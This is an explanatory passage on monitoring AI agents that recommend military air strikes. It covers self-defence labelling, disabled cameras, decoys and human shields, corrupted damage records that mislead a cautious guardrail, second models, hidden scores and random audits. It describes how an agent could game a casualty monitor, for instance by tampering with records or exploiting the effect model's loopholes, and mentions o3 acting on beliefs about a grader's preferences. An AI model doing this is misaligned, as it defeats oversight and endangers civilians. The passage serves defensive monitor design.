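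By late 2018, the task force was claiming self-defence for about 80% of the air strikes it called in, according to an Air Force officer who had reviewed them, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front line. Two former task force members told the paper that the unit's strike cell, Talon Anvil, claimed self-defence for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting. The paper also reported that the cell began to turn drone cameras away from targets shortly before impact, so that there was no video of the result.

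By these accounts, the strike received less scrutiny beforehand because of its label, and the missing video made it harder to find out afterwards whether it had been a mistake. Neither required anyone to falsify a casualty estimate, so a monitor that examined only the quality of the forecasts would have found nothing wrong.

The accounts are partly disputed. The Army reviewed the best-known of these strikes, at Baghuz in March 2019, and concluded in 2022 that the ground commander had not broken the law of war or the rules of engagement. A high share of self-defence claims also does not prove abuse, since the task force was supporting local allies who were often in combat, but it is a good reason to look more closely. If an agent's share of "urgent" strikes rose from 20% to 80% in a month without an increase in fighting, its monitor should send the new cases to a person. The monitor should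 also check each claim against facts that the agent does not supply, such as the distance from the target to the nearest friendly troops.

### Decoys and human shields

Enemies distort forecasts as well. Serbian forces in Kosovo in 1999 put out dummy tanks and guns for NATO aircraft to bomb. The law of war allows decoys. A strike on a decoy may harm nearby civilians for no military gain, and a monitor that forecasts only the harm would miss the lack of gain.

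Human shields are different because they raise the forecast of civilian harm without making it wrong. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq held foreigners at sites that it expected the United States to bomb. An effect model would have been right to count those people. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields, but also states that a violation by one side does not release the other from its duties to civilians. An agent must therefore not be able to lower a forecast by labelling the people near a target as shields.

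An enemy that learns the monitor's limits can work out how many civilians it needs to keep near a weapon to protect it. This is a reason to keep the limits secret, but then the public and the courts cannot judge whether they are acceptable. Varying the limits with the importance of the target, as commanders did with the old casualty cutoff, makes them harder to exploit. So does referring a strike to a person instead of refusing it, since the enemy cannot be sure what the person will decide.

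### When the record shows no harm

An effect model that learns from experience depends on the damage record, and errors there can turn the model against the truth. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues analyse this problem for the guardrail that relies on the most cautious plausible theory. They compare two theories that agree about everything except what counts as harm:

- In the true theory, the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred.
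- In the recording theory, it is 1 when somebody has recorded harm.

Accurate records fit both theories equally well, so adding more of them doesn't change how plausible one theory is relative to the other. They therefore cannot train the guardrail to judge actions by civilian deaths rather than by database entries.

Now suppose a strike hits an occupied house while the camera is off, and the record shows no harm. The true theory gave a 90% chance that the record would show harm, and the recording theory, which takes account of the missing camera, gave 10%. If the two theories started out equally likely, this one false entry cuts the true theory's probability from 50% to 10%:

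(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

A second false entry of the same kind cuts it to about 1%. The guardrail's calculations are correct, but the false entries lead it to predict that strikes with the camera off are harmless. An agent that seeks approval for its actions would then do best with the camera off. A broken camera or an overworked analyst could produce the same false entries without anyone intending it.

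Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which the guardrail keeps even quite unlikely theories on its list. The true theory will then very probably remain on the list until the recording first fails. If tampering with the record counts as harm under that theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The protection is weaker after a successful attempt, because the false entry is evidence against the true theory.

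A military monitor should treat interference with the record as a violation even if nobody gets hurt. If an agent proposes to move a camera, delete a log or change how analysts classify damage, the monitor should refer the action to a person whatever the casualty forecast. When investigators find a false entry, they should also retrain the effect model without the suspect records, because correcting only future entries would not remove what the model learned from the false one.

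The guardrail's designers leave open the harder problem of how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". An agent can find such loopholes even when every record is accurate.

### Independent sensors

The most direct protection is to give the monitor its own view of the scene. A second drone, a satellite image or a report from troops on the ground can reveal people the agent left out, whether by mistake or not. These sources can also show whether a strike was really urgent and what damage it did.

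A force that keeps a second drone on each target to check the agent's sensors can watch only half as many targets. The benefit of the second drone depends on why the agent's sensors fail. Suppose each of two cameras misses the people in 20% of occupied houses. If the causes are unrelated, both cameras will miss them in only 4%. If the cause is a solid roof, both will miss them in the same 20%, and the second camera adds nothing. A different type of source, such as phone data or a call to a local official, may help more than a better camera. Even good pictures may not correct a wrong entry in a shared database, as at Minab.

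### A second effect model

A second model can check the first if its errors are different. In the example with 20 options, the first model's lowest forecast averages 1.3. If a second model with unrelated errors then assesses only the chosen option, its forecast averages 5, the correct value. The second model's forecasts were not used to choose the option, so the choice did not favour its errors.

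The gap between the two forecasts can also be evidence of distortion. A large gap on a single strike proves little, because with errors of this size, two undistorted forecasts differ by 3 or more casualties nearly 30% of the time. But if the second model's forecasts average 3.7 casualties higher over 30 strikes, chance is not a believable explanation.

Apart from the extra computing, the main drawback of a second model is more false alarms. If each model wrongly stops 5% of proper actions and their errors are unrelated, a monitor that allows an action only when it passes both models will wrongly stop nearly 10%. Developers also have to make the second model different enough from the first, because two models that use the same population table or leave out the same kinds of harm will make the same errors. In the radio station example, a second blast model would miss the harm, which comes from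 the loss of power.

The second model also loses its value if developers use it to improve the agent. Even if its forecasts are never part of the reward, discarding every version of the agent that fails its check selects for versions that pass, including any whose harmful effects the model fails to predict. Developers should therefore reserve at least one model for final tests and replace it after repeated use.

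### Hidden scores

The monitor could show officers the forecast but tell the agent only whether it may go ahead, so that the agent learns less about the effect model's weaknesses. Hiding the scores is easy, but it makes the agent less useful. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one agent completed less of its work when it no longer received the real explanation of each forecast. As a compromise, the monitor could give the agent reasons it can act on, such as "there may be people in the building to the east", without the score or the limit.

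Hiding scores also does not remove the incentive to please the monitor. The o3 versions in the promise test acted on beliefs about the grader's preferences that they had learned from invented documents. A military agent might form similar beliefs from published doctrine, or from the pattern of approvals and refusals it receives. If those beliefs were wrong, it would distort its behaviour to satisfy preferences the monitor does not have.

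### Random audits

An armed force could pick some proposed actions at random and study each in much more depth, using a detailed simulation, new images and a person to check the records. It should pick them only after the agent has submitted its proposals, so that the agent cannot be more honest in the ones it knows will be checked.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day and auditors study 2% of them. At two hours each, the 20 studies would take 40 hours of computing, slightly more than the whole staged scheme described earlier. If the agent's influence has made 10 of the day's 1,000 forecasts seriously wrong, and a full study always reveals this, the chance of finding at least one is:

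1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% in a day

Over a week it is about 76%. Audits are therefore a good way to discover a habit but a poor way to stop a single disaster, because any one action has a 98% chance of escaping audit. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing more cases from places where an underestimate would do the most harm, such as crowded districts, as long as the agent can't assume that its actions elsewhere will escape audit.

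An audit before the strike can prevent the harm but delays the mission. Auditing afterwards avoids the delay and can use the damage assessment, but it can only protect people in later strikes. A fuller simulation also repeats any errors in the information it starts from. If the agent reports that an occupied house is empty and the auditors accept this, their forecast will leave out the people inside, however detailed the simulation is.

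Developers can test all of these defences before a war in simulated campaigns where they know the true number of casualties. They could train one group of agents with the forecast in the reward and another without it, then compare the forecasts with the true harm at each stage. If both fall, the agents are learning to be careful. If the forecasts fall but the true harm does not, the agents are learning the effect model's mistakes. Developers can then count how many of those cases each defence catches. They could also adapt the o3 experiment by leading one copy of an agent to believe that its monitor checks only the forecast and another to believe that it checks the actual damage. A careful agent would choose the same strikes either way.
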